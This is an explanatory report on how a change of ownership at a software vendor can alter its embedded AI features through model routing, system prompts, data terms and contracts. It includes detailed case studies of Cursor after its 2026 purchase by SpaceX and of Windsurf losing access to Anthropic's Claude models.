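# What happens to the AI features in a software product when the vendor is sold

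## How an AI feature depends on the company that owns the product

Many software products have embedded AI features, which are functions that run on an artificial intelligence model, such as code completion in a programmer's editor, written summaries of video calls, or the ordering of posts in a social feed. The vendor, which is the company that sells or runs the product, often sends each request to a model supplier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and shows the answer to its customer, who may be a person or an organisation. The customer has a contract with the vendor and usually none with the supplier.

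A change of control is a transaction that lets a different person or company direct the vendor. The new owner can then decide which model the feature uses, what the feature refuses to do, where the data goes and who can check the results. All of this can change without the customer installing anything, and the product may look the same the day after the sale.

Outsiders have only a partial picture of which organisations depend on which others for AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart supply, investment and ownership links among about 9,700 organisations. Its coverage is densest around the large model providers, and public documents omit private deals, so the map can miss a small vendor's contract with its supplier.

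### One request, step by step

Suppose a project manager at an engineering firm missed Tuesday's budget meeting and asks the firm's meeting-notes tool what the group decided about the bridge contract. The tool returns a paragraph a few seconds later. Vendors of real tools document most of the steps between such a question and its answer.

The user writes the question and can see it, but the vendor chooses the service that has already transcribed the meeting. In *Security, privacy, and how it all works*, the note-taking company Granola names Deepgram and Assembly as examples of its transcription providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of its AI providers. Each is a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on the vendor's behalf. If the vendor publishes a list of its subprocessors, a customer can learn that it has switched providers by rereading the list.

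Next, the vendor adds its own hidden instructions, known as a system prompt. These might limit answers to five sentences and forbid the model from judging anyone's performance. The supplier may have placed other instructions above them. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the supplier's text takes precedence over the vendor's, the vendor's takes precedence over the user's, and most parties see only what they wrote themselves. The paper tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups, and all six produced more biased descriptions when the demographic information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A new owner can therefore change the answers by editing the system prompt, without touching the model, and the customer can't read either version. Customers also can't rely on asking the model, because Microsoft's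 Azure service suggests a prompt to vendors that tells the model to keep its rules confidential.

The tool then looks for relevant documents, here the meeting transcript and perhaps last month's budget, and attaches passages from them to the question. Microsoft describes this step, called grounding, in its application card for the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot draws only on material that the user already has permission to open. The customer's administrator sets those permissions and can inspect them. But the vendor sets the search rules, and a customer would notice a change in them only through its effects, such as an answer that overlooks a document the tool used to find.

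The vendor also sets the rules for which model receives each request, known as model routing. In *Models, Processing, Storage, and Usage*, the video-call company Zoom lists its own models alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reserves the right to change the mix "at any time". Customers can restrict processing to models that Zoom hosts itself, or to those plus outside models that Zoom runs on Amazon's cloud. They may lose some features by doing so, and Zoom still chooses among the permitted models. Granola says in *Models & training* that it continuously switches between models for its summaries. It lets users pick a model in its chat function but does not let them bring their own.

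Even the vendor may not know exactly which model its AI feature is using, because the supplier controls what runs behind a model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine suppliers and found that all nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently pointed to. From May 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese supplier, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving through several versions of the model behind it. No supplier in the sample gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one in its safety documents, and none disclosed in its responses how it had routed a request.

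A vendor that notices different answers still has to work out why. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) list four possible causes: new model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new safety policy, a change in the serving system, and ordinary randomness. In their small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, chance remains a plausible explanation.

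The vendor's filters check the answer before the project manager sees it. Microsoft's card lists content classifiers and checks for security, compliance and privacy at this stage. If the customer gets a refusal or an incomplete answer, they cannot tell whether the vendor's filter, the supplier's filter or the model itself caused it.

Finally, products differ in what data their AI features keep and who keeps it. Microsoft logs interactions with Copilot Chat so that customers can audit them, with controls that vary by subscription. Zoom has zero data retention terms with its outside model suppliers, so they do not keep customer content, with limited exceptions for safety purposes such as detecting child abuse material. Granola keeps transcripts but not audio, and by default it trains on anonymised data from customers outside its enterprise plan, who can opt out. Customers can read these terms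 and change some of the settings, but they cannot see where their data goes.

Zoom lets an administrator discard a meeting's transcript after the service writes a summary. This helps privacy, but nobody can later run the same meeting through a newer model, which would be a simple way for the customer to compare the feature before and after a change.

### Four things to follow after a sale

The steps involve four things that a new owner can change. *Model choice* covers the routing rules and the version behind the model's name. *Safety configuration* covers the hidden instructions, filters and refusal rules, and any moderation staff. *Data handling* covers what data the feature collects and retrieves, which companies receive it, how long they keep it and whether anyone trains models on it. *Monitoring* covers the logging, testing, audits and outside research that people can use to see how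 the feature behaves.

A buyer can change the model, its filters and researchers' access separately. It might keep the model and remove a filter, or leave both alone and end the access researchers use for monitoring. Losing that monitoring does the least visible damage at first, but it makes every later change harder to detect.

Knowledge of the feature is also spread unevenly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the companies that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, and that users understand their own needs best but may not know about limitations that arise earlier in the supply chain. If the few people at the vendor who know why a filter exists leave after a sale, neither the model's developer nor the customer can easily replace their knowledge.

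### What each kind of deal does to the vendor's contracts

The vendor gets access to models through contracts with suppliers, and it makes promises about data and service in contracts with customers. The legal form of the sale partly determines what happens to these contracts. Many restrict assignment, which is the transfer of a contract from one party to another company. Some also have a change-of-control clause, which gives one side a right, such as the right to terminate, when the other side gets a new owner.

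The table combines three sources. *Basic Transaction Structures in Health Care M&A* (Bab and Tartakovskiy, 2016) covers conventional deals, *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers licence-and-hire deals, and the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365* contains the American bankruptcy rules.

| Deal | What happens | The vendor's existing contracts, in general |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | The buyer acquires the vendor's shares, and the vendor becomes its subsidiary | They stay with the vendor. A ban on assignment usually has no effect, but a change-of-control clause may |
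| Merger in which the vendor survives | The buyer merges a subsidiary into the vendor (a "reverse triangular" merger) | Usually the same as in a share purchase |
| Merger in which the vendor disappears | The vendor merges into the buyer's subsidiary (a "forward triangular" merger) | They pass to the subsidiary automatically, which counts as an assignment |
| Asset purchase | The buyer picks the assets and liabilities it wants | Only the chosen contracts move, and those that restrict assignment need the other side's consent |
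| Licence-and-hire deal | A larger company hires the key staff and licenses the technology | They stay with the vendor, which may lack the people to perform them |
| Minority stake | An investor buys less than half of the shares | They stay with the vendor. A clause that requires majority ownership does not apply |
| Sale in bankruptcy | A trustee, with the court's approval, keeps, transfers or rejects contracts | Most bans on assignment lose their force, with exceptions |

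Courts have disagreed about whether a merger assigns the vendor's contracts when the vendor survives it. Roche, the pharmaceutical company, bought BioVeris through such a merger, and a business partner argued that this broke a ban on assignment "by operation of law or otherwise". A Delaware court ruled for Roche in 2013. Kennedy, Gingold and colleagues (2013) note in *Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* that federal courts in California and New Jersey had decided the same question the other way. Earlier in the Delaware case, the plaintiffs had alleged that within months of the merger BioVeris laid off all 200 employees and told customers that its product lines were ending, which suggests that a contract can remain in force after the business meant to perform it has closed. Drafters can avoid the dispute over assignment by defining a change of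 control as an assignment, as a sample clause does in the Idaho State Bar's *Impact of Acquisition Structures on the Effect of Anti-Assignment Provisions*.

Contract clauses that apply when a vendor changes owner may not cover a licence-and-hire deal, because the vendor may have no new owner. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and paid about $650 million, of which $620 million was for a licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Inflection's chief operating officer still described it as "a wholly independent company". Hutchinson explains that this type of deal avoids the antitrust filing and waiting period of an ordinary acquisition. The Federation of American Scientists warns that these deals often hollow out the company that remains. A customer may then have the same contract with a vendor that no longer employs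 the people who built the feature.

The categories also overlap. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data company, but Hutchinson groups the deal with the licence-and-hire cases. Google hired leading staff from Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, and took a non-exclusive licence, and the startup Cognition then agreed to buy the rest of the company (Tech Brew, 2025).

If the vendor goes bankrupt, a model supplier may have to accept a new owner that it could have turned away in an ordinary asset sale. The trustee can transfer a contract despite a ban on assignment if there is adequate assurance that the new holder will perform it. The other party generally cannot end the contract under a clause that permits termination on insolvency. If the trustee rejects the contract instead, the law treats the rejection as a breach. The main exception to the trustee's power to transfer covers contracts where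 other law excuses a party from dealing with a substitute. The law firm Reinhart, in *Contracts That Cannot Be Assigned Under Section 365(C)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code*, gives trademark licences and federal government contracts as examples.

### Three routes from a sale to a changed feature

Changes to an AI feature are often the buyer's choice. The buyer may own a model and want the vendor's product to use it, or it may see a moderation team as an expense. It may not need anyone's permission, because vendors have already reserved much of this freedom in their terms. Whoever bought a company with terms like Zoom's would inherit the right to change models at any time.

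A model supplier can also cut off a product because of its new owner. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, such as China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The rule applies wherever the barred company operates, so a vendor in Singapore could lose Claude, Anthropic's model, if a Chinese company bought most of its shares. Cursor, a code editor, lost OpenAI's models after SpaceX bought it in 2026.

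In other cases a contract or a law leaves the parties little choice. A data licence may end automatically when the vendor gets a new owner. US law restricts the transfer of federal government contracts, so the buyer of a vendor's assets cannot simply take over a feature that a federal agency uses. Regulators can also demand changes as a condition of a deal. In the drug industry, for example, Actavis and Forest Laboratories gave up the rights to market certain drugs in 2014 to settle an antitrust complaint about their merger (Bab and Tartakovskiy).

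The route determines where a customer should look for a remedy. For example, a promise from the buyer does little to help if the supplier has withdrawn the model, and a second supplier does not help if the buyer has removed the filters.

### Did the sale cause the change?

An AI feature can also change without a sale. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's own models, from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model spends reasoning before it answers, and at the high setting some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. After the change, other users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

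Two more changes overlapped with that one or followed it. On March 26, a bug began making Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. On April 16, the company added a hidden instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. None of the three changes affected the API that other companies use to access the models.

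In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic explains why the cause of the reported problems was hard to find. Each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic had access to the code, the settings and the release dates, which customers of a newly sold vendor normally lack.

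Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that users suspected Anthropic of saving money or diverting computing power to Mythos, a stronger model then in testing, but Anthropic denied this. Another theory was that people had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws. If Anthropic had been sold that February, users would have suspected the sale too, because the dates would have fit well.

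An AI feature's behavior can change substantially without documentation, leaving the cause uncertain. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave in response to a prompt containing ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Higher scores meant more validation. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, then from 70 to 75 two weeks later, without a documented version change. The average through the programming interface stayed at 24.8, so a customer who tested only there would have missed the shift. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* attributes the shift to an unannounced configuration change, but the evidence is circumstantial. It consists of the timing and a post Musk shared about new system prompts, which cited sources inside xAI.

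An AI feature may change around the time of a sale without the sale being the cause. A vendor that is short of money may dismiss its moderators and look for a buyer in the same quarter, in which case the shortage explains both. A supplier may retire an old model for all its clients a week after the deal closes. A sale can also affect a feature before the deal closes, if a supplier acts on news of the negotiations.

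Some evidence can help show whether a sale caused a change in an AI feature. A notice from the model supplier that gives the new owner as the reason ties the change directly to the sale, whereas a product plan that included the change before the sale talks began suggests another cause. If rival products on the same model changed in the same week, the supplier is the more likely cause. Statistical tests can help establish whether the feature changed at all. Timing alone is weak evidence when the vendor may switch models at any time.

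## Cursor after its purchase by SpaceX

Cursor is a code editor with AI features that complete lines as a programmer types, answer questions about a project, and run agents, which let a model carry out a task over many steps. Its maker, Anysphere, offers its own models and those of outside suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX had absorbed xAI and its Grok models in February, so Cursor's new owner competed with Cursor's outside suppliers.

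Two weeks after the closing, OpenAI announced plans to stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026).

### Joint work before the closing

*SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that an April agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June, as Nusca reported in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) a few days after SpaceX's shares began trading.

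Cursor's product was changing before the acquisition closed. In its closing announcement, Cursor (2026) traces the acquisition to an April partnership with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, that was meant to speed up Cursor's model training. In July, Cursor began offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceXAI. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, two days before the closing.

August 14, when the deal closed, is a poor dividing line for a before-and-after comparison because joint work had begun four months earlier. Measuring how the partnership and the sale together changed Cursor's answers requires test results from before April.

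Cursor also told customers that SpaceX's computing power could help it build stronger models and offer them at lower cost. The only product it cited as evidence for this forecast was Grok 4.6.

### OpenAI's notice

OpenAI published its reasons on August 28 in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Its custom contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel once Cursor had a new owner. OpenAI chose to cancel and gave the longest notice the contract allowed, which put the proposed shutoff 76 days away.

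In the meantime, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already offered, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including Astra, which it was about to release. OpenAI told customers on a help page about the transition that Cursor could end the arrangement earlier.

OpenAI based its case on the record of Elon Musk's other companies and did not accuse Cursor of anything. It praised the Cursor team, with which it had worked for nearly four years. It said that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company in 2022, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI concluded that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, and added that it was more accountable than before for how others used a model as capable as Astra.

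The admission about xAI is the stronger of the two examples because Musk made it himself. It concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A coding product that sends many requests to OpenAI gets many answers back, and those answers could be used for distillation. The worry was therefore plausible, although OpenAI offered no evidence that anyone had used Cursor's traffic this way.

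The clause also meant OpenAI had to decide early. SpaceX had owned Cursor for only 14 days when OpenAI gave notice, too short a time to show how it would behave as a customer. If OpenAI had waited to find out, it might have lost the right to cancel. Under such a clause, even a supplier with only moderate doubts has a good reason to give notice and negotiate afterwards, which may be what OpenAI did.

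### The deadline passes

The cutoff never happened, although news coverage in August treated it as settled. Moon's report for Engadget (2026), for example, was headlined *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. A customer who planned around such reports would have spent the autumn preparing unnecessarily.

On November 12, the day of the deadline, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) still described access to OpenAI's models as temporary after SpaceX had renamed the product. Customers could therefore use the models for almost three weeks without knowing how long access would last.

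The December agreement restored the old arrangement and also gave the product access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said it would give more developers and businesses access to Astra models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). Constantin adds that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies. OpenAI's public description is too general for a customer to tell whether these protections are contract terms, technical checks on the traffic, or both.

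If the protections include new checks on prompts or answers, programmers might see refusals that the same model did not give in the summer. Those refusals would result from a change in the feature's safety configuration that followed from the sale. No published test compares the two periods.

Cursor kept its existing OpenAI models throughout but could not offer OpenAI's new ones under its contract until December. Customers therefore lost less than the August headlines suggested. The sale clearly caused the delay, since OpenAI gave the new owner as its reason in the title of its notice.

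### Contract worries or competition

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act. It sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor, and its help page recommended the Codex extension as one way for Cursor's users to keep using its models. Cursor was already shipping a rival's model, Grok 4.5, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). OpenAI had also spent a year in court with Musk, whose lawsuit against the company failed in May.

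By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said within hours of OpenAI's announcement that his company planned to add computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor, according to a news report on the site of the stock exchange operator Euronext. Anthropic competes with SpaceX too, so rivalry alone does not make a supplier leave. But Anthropic had an ongoing partnership with SpaceX, which gave it a reason to stay regardless of what it thought of Musk's record on contracts. Anthropic does not object to cutoffs on principle, since it withdrew Claude from Windsurf in 2025 when OpenAI was expected to buy that company.

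The December agreement somewhat supports OpenAI's stated reasons. SpaceX was as much a competitor in December as in August, but OpenAI said it had since gained protection for its models and their outputs, which was the subject of its complaint. The facts are also consistent with OpenAI using its right to cancel as leverage for a better contract. Both explanations could be true, and the practical difference for customers is small because their access depended on a negotiation they had no part in either way.

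### What a customer's own key would have kept

OpenAI told customers that they could keep using its models in Cursor through an arrangement known as bring your own key. The customer opens an account with the model supplier, enters the access key in the vendor's product and pays the supplier directly. OpenAI's help page shows that this would have covered only part of Cursor.

A customer's key works in the Chat and Agent features that run locally in Cursor's desktop app. It does not work in these parts of the product:

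- Tab, which completes code as the programmer types
- Auto, which chooses a model for each request
- cloud and background agents, and automations
- the command-line tool
- the interfaces through which other software calls Cursor

If Cursor had lost access to OpenAI's models, a programmer with her own OpenAI key could still have used one when she asked the agent on her laptop to fix a bug. She could not have used one if she had handed the bug to a cloud agent to work on overnight, because Cursor supplied the models for cloud agents.

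She would also have paid OpenAI for these requests at its API prices, separately from her Cursor subscription. A ChatGPT subscription does not cover them. Companies that already buy OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure or a similar gateway could have connected that account instead, but the same gaps in coverage would have applied, and some of the model's settings might not have been available. The Codex extension bypasses Cursor's model menu, but it is a separate agent that runs inside the editor and does not change which model Cursor's own features use.

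Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that requests made with a customer's own key still pass through Cursor's servers, where Cursor builds the final prompt. The customer chooses and pays for the model, but a company that SpaceX owns still writes part of the instructions and handles the code on its way to the supplier. A key would therefore have helped a customer who worried about the missing model, but not one who worried about the new owner.

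Own-key requests also pass through Cursor's servers, so they pose some of the same risk that SpaceX will collect the answers of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI has a direct account with each customer who uses their own key, and it can limit or end that customer's use separately. In the notice, OpenAI explained that it prefers custom contracts with large partners, which suggests that it cared about this kind of control as well as about the data.

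### Grok's place in the product

Cursor offered Grok before SpaceX bought the company. A February 2026 entry in Slack's app directory lists xAI, which makes Grok, among Cursor's model suppliers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Cursor's own models. Grok's presence in the menu after August is therefore not evidence of the new owner's influence.

On the web page announcing that the deal had closed, the "Models" menu links to pages for Grok and for Composer, Cursor's own model, but not to a page for any outside supplier. On November 30, SpaceX gave the whole product the Grok name (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The new brand, Grok Build, covers both Cursor's editor and a SpaceX coding tool that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

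The merger of the two tools also brought outside models into SpaceX's own software. AlternativeTo reports that the terminal tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task. The support for outside models suggests that SpaceX did not intend to close the product to competitors.

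Ehsan argues in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026) that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model powered it. Cursor remained neutral in the sense that it continued to offer competitors' models. Neutrality can also mean that a vendor gives its own models no advantage in defaults, prices or routing, which is much harder to check from outside.

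A programmer using Cursor can pick a model such as Claude from a menu or leave the choice to Auto, which follows Cursor's routing rules. Auto is the feature to watch after the sale, because a new owner with its own models has an obvious interest in those rules. If those models are cheaper, the owner would also have a legitimate reason to favour them, since Cursor has promised customers lower costs. Showing that the sale shifted Auto's choices towards Grok would require routing records from before April and after August, which Cursor has but its customers do not, along with the quality and price of each model at the time.

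### The data-use page, edit by edit

Cursor explains on its data-use page what happens to customers' code. Most of what the page describes depends on whether the customer uses Privacy Mode, a setting that stops Cursor from training on their data. Cursor edited the page three times in 2026: on June 9, between SpaceX's option and the purchase agreement; on July 15, between the agreement and the closing; and on August 29, two weeks after the closing.

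The monitoring service ConductAtlas (2026) archives such pages and compares successive versions. In the table, the wording before June 9 comes from ConductAtlas's archive (*Privacy Mode Training Data Opt-Out*), and the wording after that date comes from Cursor's page. The July changes come from ConductAtlas's comparison of the two texts, and the August changes come from its record of that edit, *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026).

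| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, Privacy Mode on | Neither Cursor ("us") nor "any third-party" will ever train on the customer's code | Cursor will not train on customer data, and AI model providers will not store it or train on it |
| June 9, Privacy Mode on | Zero data retention at model providers; Cursor may store some code for extra features | Zero data retention agreements with all providers, except that a provider may keep data that triggers its abuse detectors. Models without such an agreement carry a label or need an administrator's consent. The sentence on extra features is gone |
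| July 15, Privacy Mode on | A pointer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention policies | SpaceXAI joins the list |
| July 15, Privacy Mode off | Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks named among the companies that run models for Cursor and may briefly store inputs and outputs | The same practice, without the names |
| July 15, Privacy Mode off | Cursor may share prompts and limited telemetry (usage data) with a model provider when the customer selects its model | Sentence removed |
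| July 15, footnote | No such sharing for accounts created before October 15, 2025 | Footnote removed |
| August 29, code indexing | Cursor uploads code in small chunks and keeps no plaintext once it has processed the request | Sentence removed |
| August 29, code indexing | Cursor may store embeddings, file names and hashes | Sentence removed |

Parts of the June edit have a reasonable explanation. Model suppliers run abuse checks and sometimes keep what they flag, so a page that mentioned only zero retention was incomplete. Cursor retired an older version of Privacy Mode at the same time, which may account for the sentence about extra features. Neither fact explains why Cursor reworded its promise about training, since abuse checks concern storage rather than training.

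In the June text, a footnote exempted customers who had switched Privacy Mode off from sharing with model providers if they had opened their accounts before October 15, 2025. Cursor removed the footnote and the sentence it qualified in the same edit. The two versions of the page don't show whether Cursor had stopped this sharing. If it had, the footnote was no longer needed and newer customers benefited. If the sharing continued, older customers lost their exemption and everyone else lost the notice that it was happening.

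Some of the July edit looks like tidying. The June page contained the sentence about sharing twice, once with the footnote and once without, which suggests careless drafting. A list of named companies goes out of date, and Cursor keeps a separate list of subprocessors, which its Slack entry refers to. Cursor added SpaceXAI in the month it began to offer Grok 4.5 and, according to ConductAtlas, added Meta to the same list on September 3. Cursor seems to extend the list as it gains suppliers, although it had offered xAI's models since at least February without listing xAI.

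The August edit looked the most suspicious, but it has the best innocent explanation, which is that Cursor was rewriting its technical documentation at the same time. ConductAtlas captured the shortened page at 00:57 UTC on August 29, which was still August 28 in the United States, the day of OpenAI's notice, so a customer could easily have concluded that Cursor had removed a privacy promise while attention was elsewhere. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded at 00:20 UTC that several documentation pages no longer described Cursor as indexing a customer's code, and that Cursor had stopped documenting a file that controlled indexing. ConductAtlas noted that the word "indexing" also disappeared from Cursor's security page.

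Cursor had indexed code by turning pieces of it into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings. If Cursor had replaced this with another kind of search, a description of how it handled embeddings would have been obsolete. But the new page no longer covers what happens to stored embeddings and file names, so customers who had already indexed their code would have to ask Cursor what became of theirs.

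ConductAtlas's automated summaries are less reliable than its archive. Its summary of the July edit lists four removed and ten modified sentences, but the captured text contains the whole page twice, so the correct figures are two and five. In one of those five, only the spacing changed. A more serious error is that its analysis of the September version still describes accounts from before October 15, 2025 as exempt from sharing, although Cursor had deleted that exemption from the page in July.

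### What "by Cursor" covers

Before June 9, Cursor promised that neither "us" nor "any third-party" would train on code in Privacy Mode. That covered SpaceX, which had to be one or the other. The new wording names only Cursor and AI model providers, and does not make clear whether a parent company counts as either.

"Cursor" can be read narrowly to mean only the company that runs the editor. A March 2026 copy of Cursor's *Privacy Policy* defines "we" as Anysphere, Inc., and the copyright line on the web page announcing the deal's closing still names Anysphere. A parent company is normally a separate legal entity from its subsidiary, so a promise by Anysphere about its own training would not by itself bind SpaceX.

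The second half of the promise fills much of that gap. Cursor says that AI model providers will not store or train on customers' data, and SpaceXAI is one of those providers because it supplies Grok. The protection is clearest when a customer selects Grok. If she selects Claude, SpaceXAI does not answer her request, but it is still a sister company of Cursor, which handles her code. Cursor's sentence covers model providers in general, so as worded it also bars SpaceXAI from training on that code. A company could still argue for a narrower reading, in which the sentence only summarises agreements about the requests each provider receives.

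Cursor's privacy policy from May 2026, archived by ConductAtlas, also promised that Cursor would not train on inputs and suggestions "or permit third parties to use them for training". The exceptions were material flagged in a security review, material the customer reported to Cursor, and cases where the customer had agreed. Cursor has since revised the policy at least twice, in late September and in October, so anyone relying on this clause should check that it is still there.

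The sale may have widened what Cursor can do with customers' data when Privacy Mode is off, without any change in wording. Cursor reserves the right to use code, prompts and editor actions to "train our models". According to ConductAtlas' *Privacy Mode Off*, that phrase was already on the page in May, when it would naturally have meant Cursor's own models. In the closing announcement, however, Cursor referred to Grok 4.6 as a model "which we released". If Grok is now one of "our models", customers who left Privacy Mode off in the spring may have agreed to more than they realised.

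A related problem arises in the Slack entry, where Cursor promised that data from customers with Privacy Mode off would never go to "third-party training". xAI was plainly a third party in February, but after August 14 Cursor could argue that its own parent is not one.

If "Cursor" were read broadly enough to include SpaceX, the promise not to train on customers' data when Privacy Mode is on would also bind SpaceX, but SpaceX would also be allowed to train on their data when Privacy Mode is off. A definition that named SpaceX and its affiliates would remove the ambiguity.

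The edits show what the wording allows, but they do not show that SpaceX has trained any model on code from customers who had Privacy Mode on. Customers have no way to check, because training happens on the companies' own computers and it is rarely possible to tell from a finished model whether one firm's private code was among the billions of lines used to train it.

### New terms and a new certificate

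ConductAtlas lists a revision to Cursor's terms of service on August 14, the day the sale closed. It replaced arbitration with lawsuits under Texas law, which customers can bring only in Texas. This change is easier to connect with the sale than the edits to the data-use page are, because of its timing and because SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas. It affects where and how customers can bring a claim if an AI feature gets worse, but it doesn't change the features themselves.

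A later change, which ConductAtlas listed on October 1, may matter more for personal data. According to its automated summary, Cursor removed from its privacy policy the statement that it does not "sell" or "share" personal data for a certain type of targeted advertising. Because ConductAtlas's other summaries contained errors, a customer should compare the two versions of the policy before drawing conclusions. Removing the statement would not prove that Cursor began to sell data.

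The day before the closing, Cursor announced that it had earned AIUC-1, a certification for the security and reliability of AI agents. The assessors could only have examined Cursor as it was before SpaceX took over, though the timing might have reassured customers nervous about the sale. Since the assessment, the company has merged the editor with another coding tool under a new name, rewritten its interface for managing agents and agreed to new protections with OpenAI. A customer who wants to rely on the certificate should ask Cursor whether the assessors have re-examined the product, and whether their work covers the terminal tool that now shares Cursor's harness.

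## Windsurf: a supplier acts before any sale

OpenAI gave notice only after Cursor had a new owner. A year earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn models from Windsurf, a rival code editor, over a reported sale to OpenAI that never took place.

Windsurf's main AI feature was Cascade, an agent that edits code across a project. Customers picked a model for Cascade from a menu, and each message used a set number of credits. Windsurf's recommended models included Anthropic's Claude.

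### From a news report to a cutoff

On May 5, 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI agrees to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2025) added that the deal had not closed and that OpenAI declined to comment. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, posted "Big announcement tomorrow!" on X that day, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, but no announcement came the next day.

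Anthropic first held back its newest models from Windsurf. When it released Claude 4 later that month, it gave direct access to Cursor, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Devin, an agent from the startup Cognition, but not to Windsurf. Techzine reported this in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). Its headline wrongly treated the purchase as complete, as did several other outlets.

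On June 3, Mohan announced that Anthropic was also cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3.x models, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI later gave Cursor 76 days' notice. The June 3 date is from Blumberg (2025), *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf’s Access to Claude Models*.

Anthropic could not have justified the cutoff with a change-of-control clause like the one OpenAI used against Cursor, because Windsurf still had the same owners. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner, Cognition, keeps online, Windsurf complained about the short notice but did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a contract. Anthropic may have had a general right to limit what it supplied.

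### What customers lost and kept

Windsurf looked for Claude capacity at other inference providers (companies that run a supplier's models on their own servers), but could not get enough at such short notice to meet demand. It therefore reserved direct access to Claude 3.x for paying customers and warned them of possible shortages. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 credit to 0.75 and recommended it as an alternative.

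Free users and people trying the Pro plan could still use Claude by supplying their own API key. Windsurf had introduced this option on May 22, before it lost Claude 3.x, and limited it to the Free and Pro plans, according to the changelog for its JetBrains plugin. Teams customers therefore could not use Claude Sonnet 4 in Windsurf until the company regained direct access in July.

| Plan | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 4 before July 16 | Claude Sonnet 4 from July 16 |
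|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Own key only | Own key only | Own key only |
| Pro | Included, with possible shortages | Own key only | Included |
| Teams | Included, with possible shortages | Not available | Included |

The search for capacity may also have changed where customers' code went. A programmer who kept using Claude 3.7 through Windsurf might have been sending her code to a different company's servers than she had the week before. Windsurf did not name the other providers in its statement, so she would have had to check its list of subprocessors to find out.

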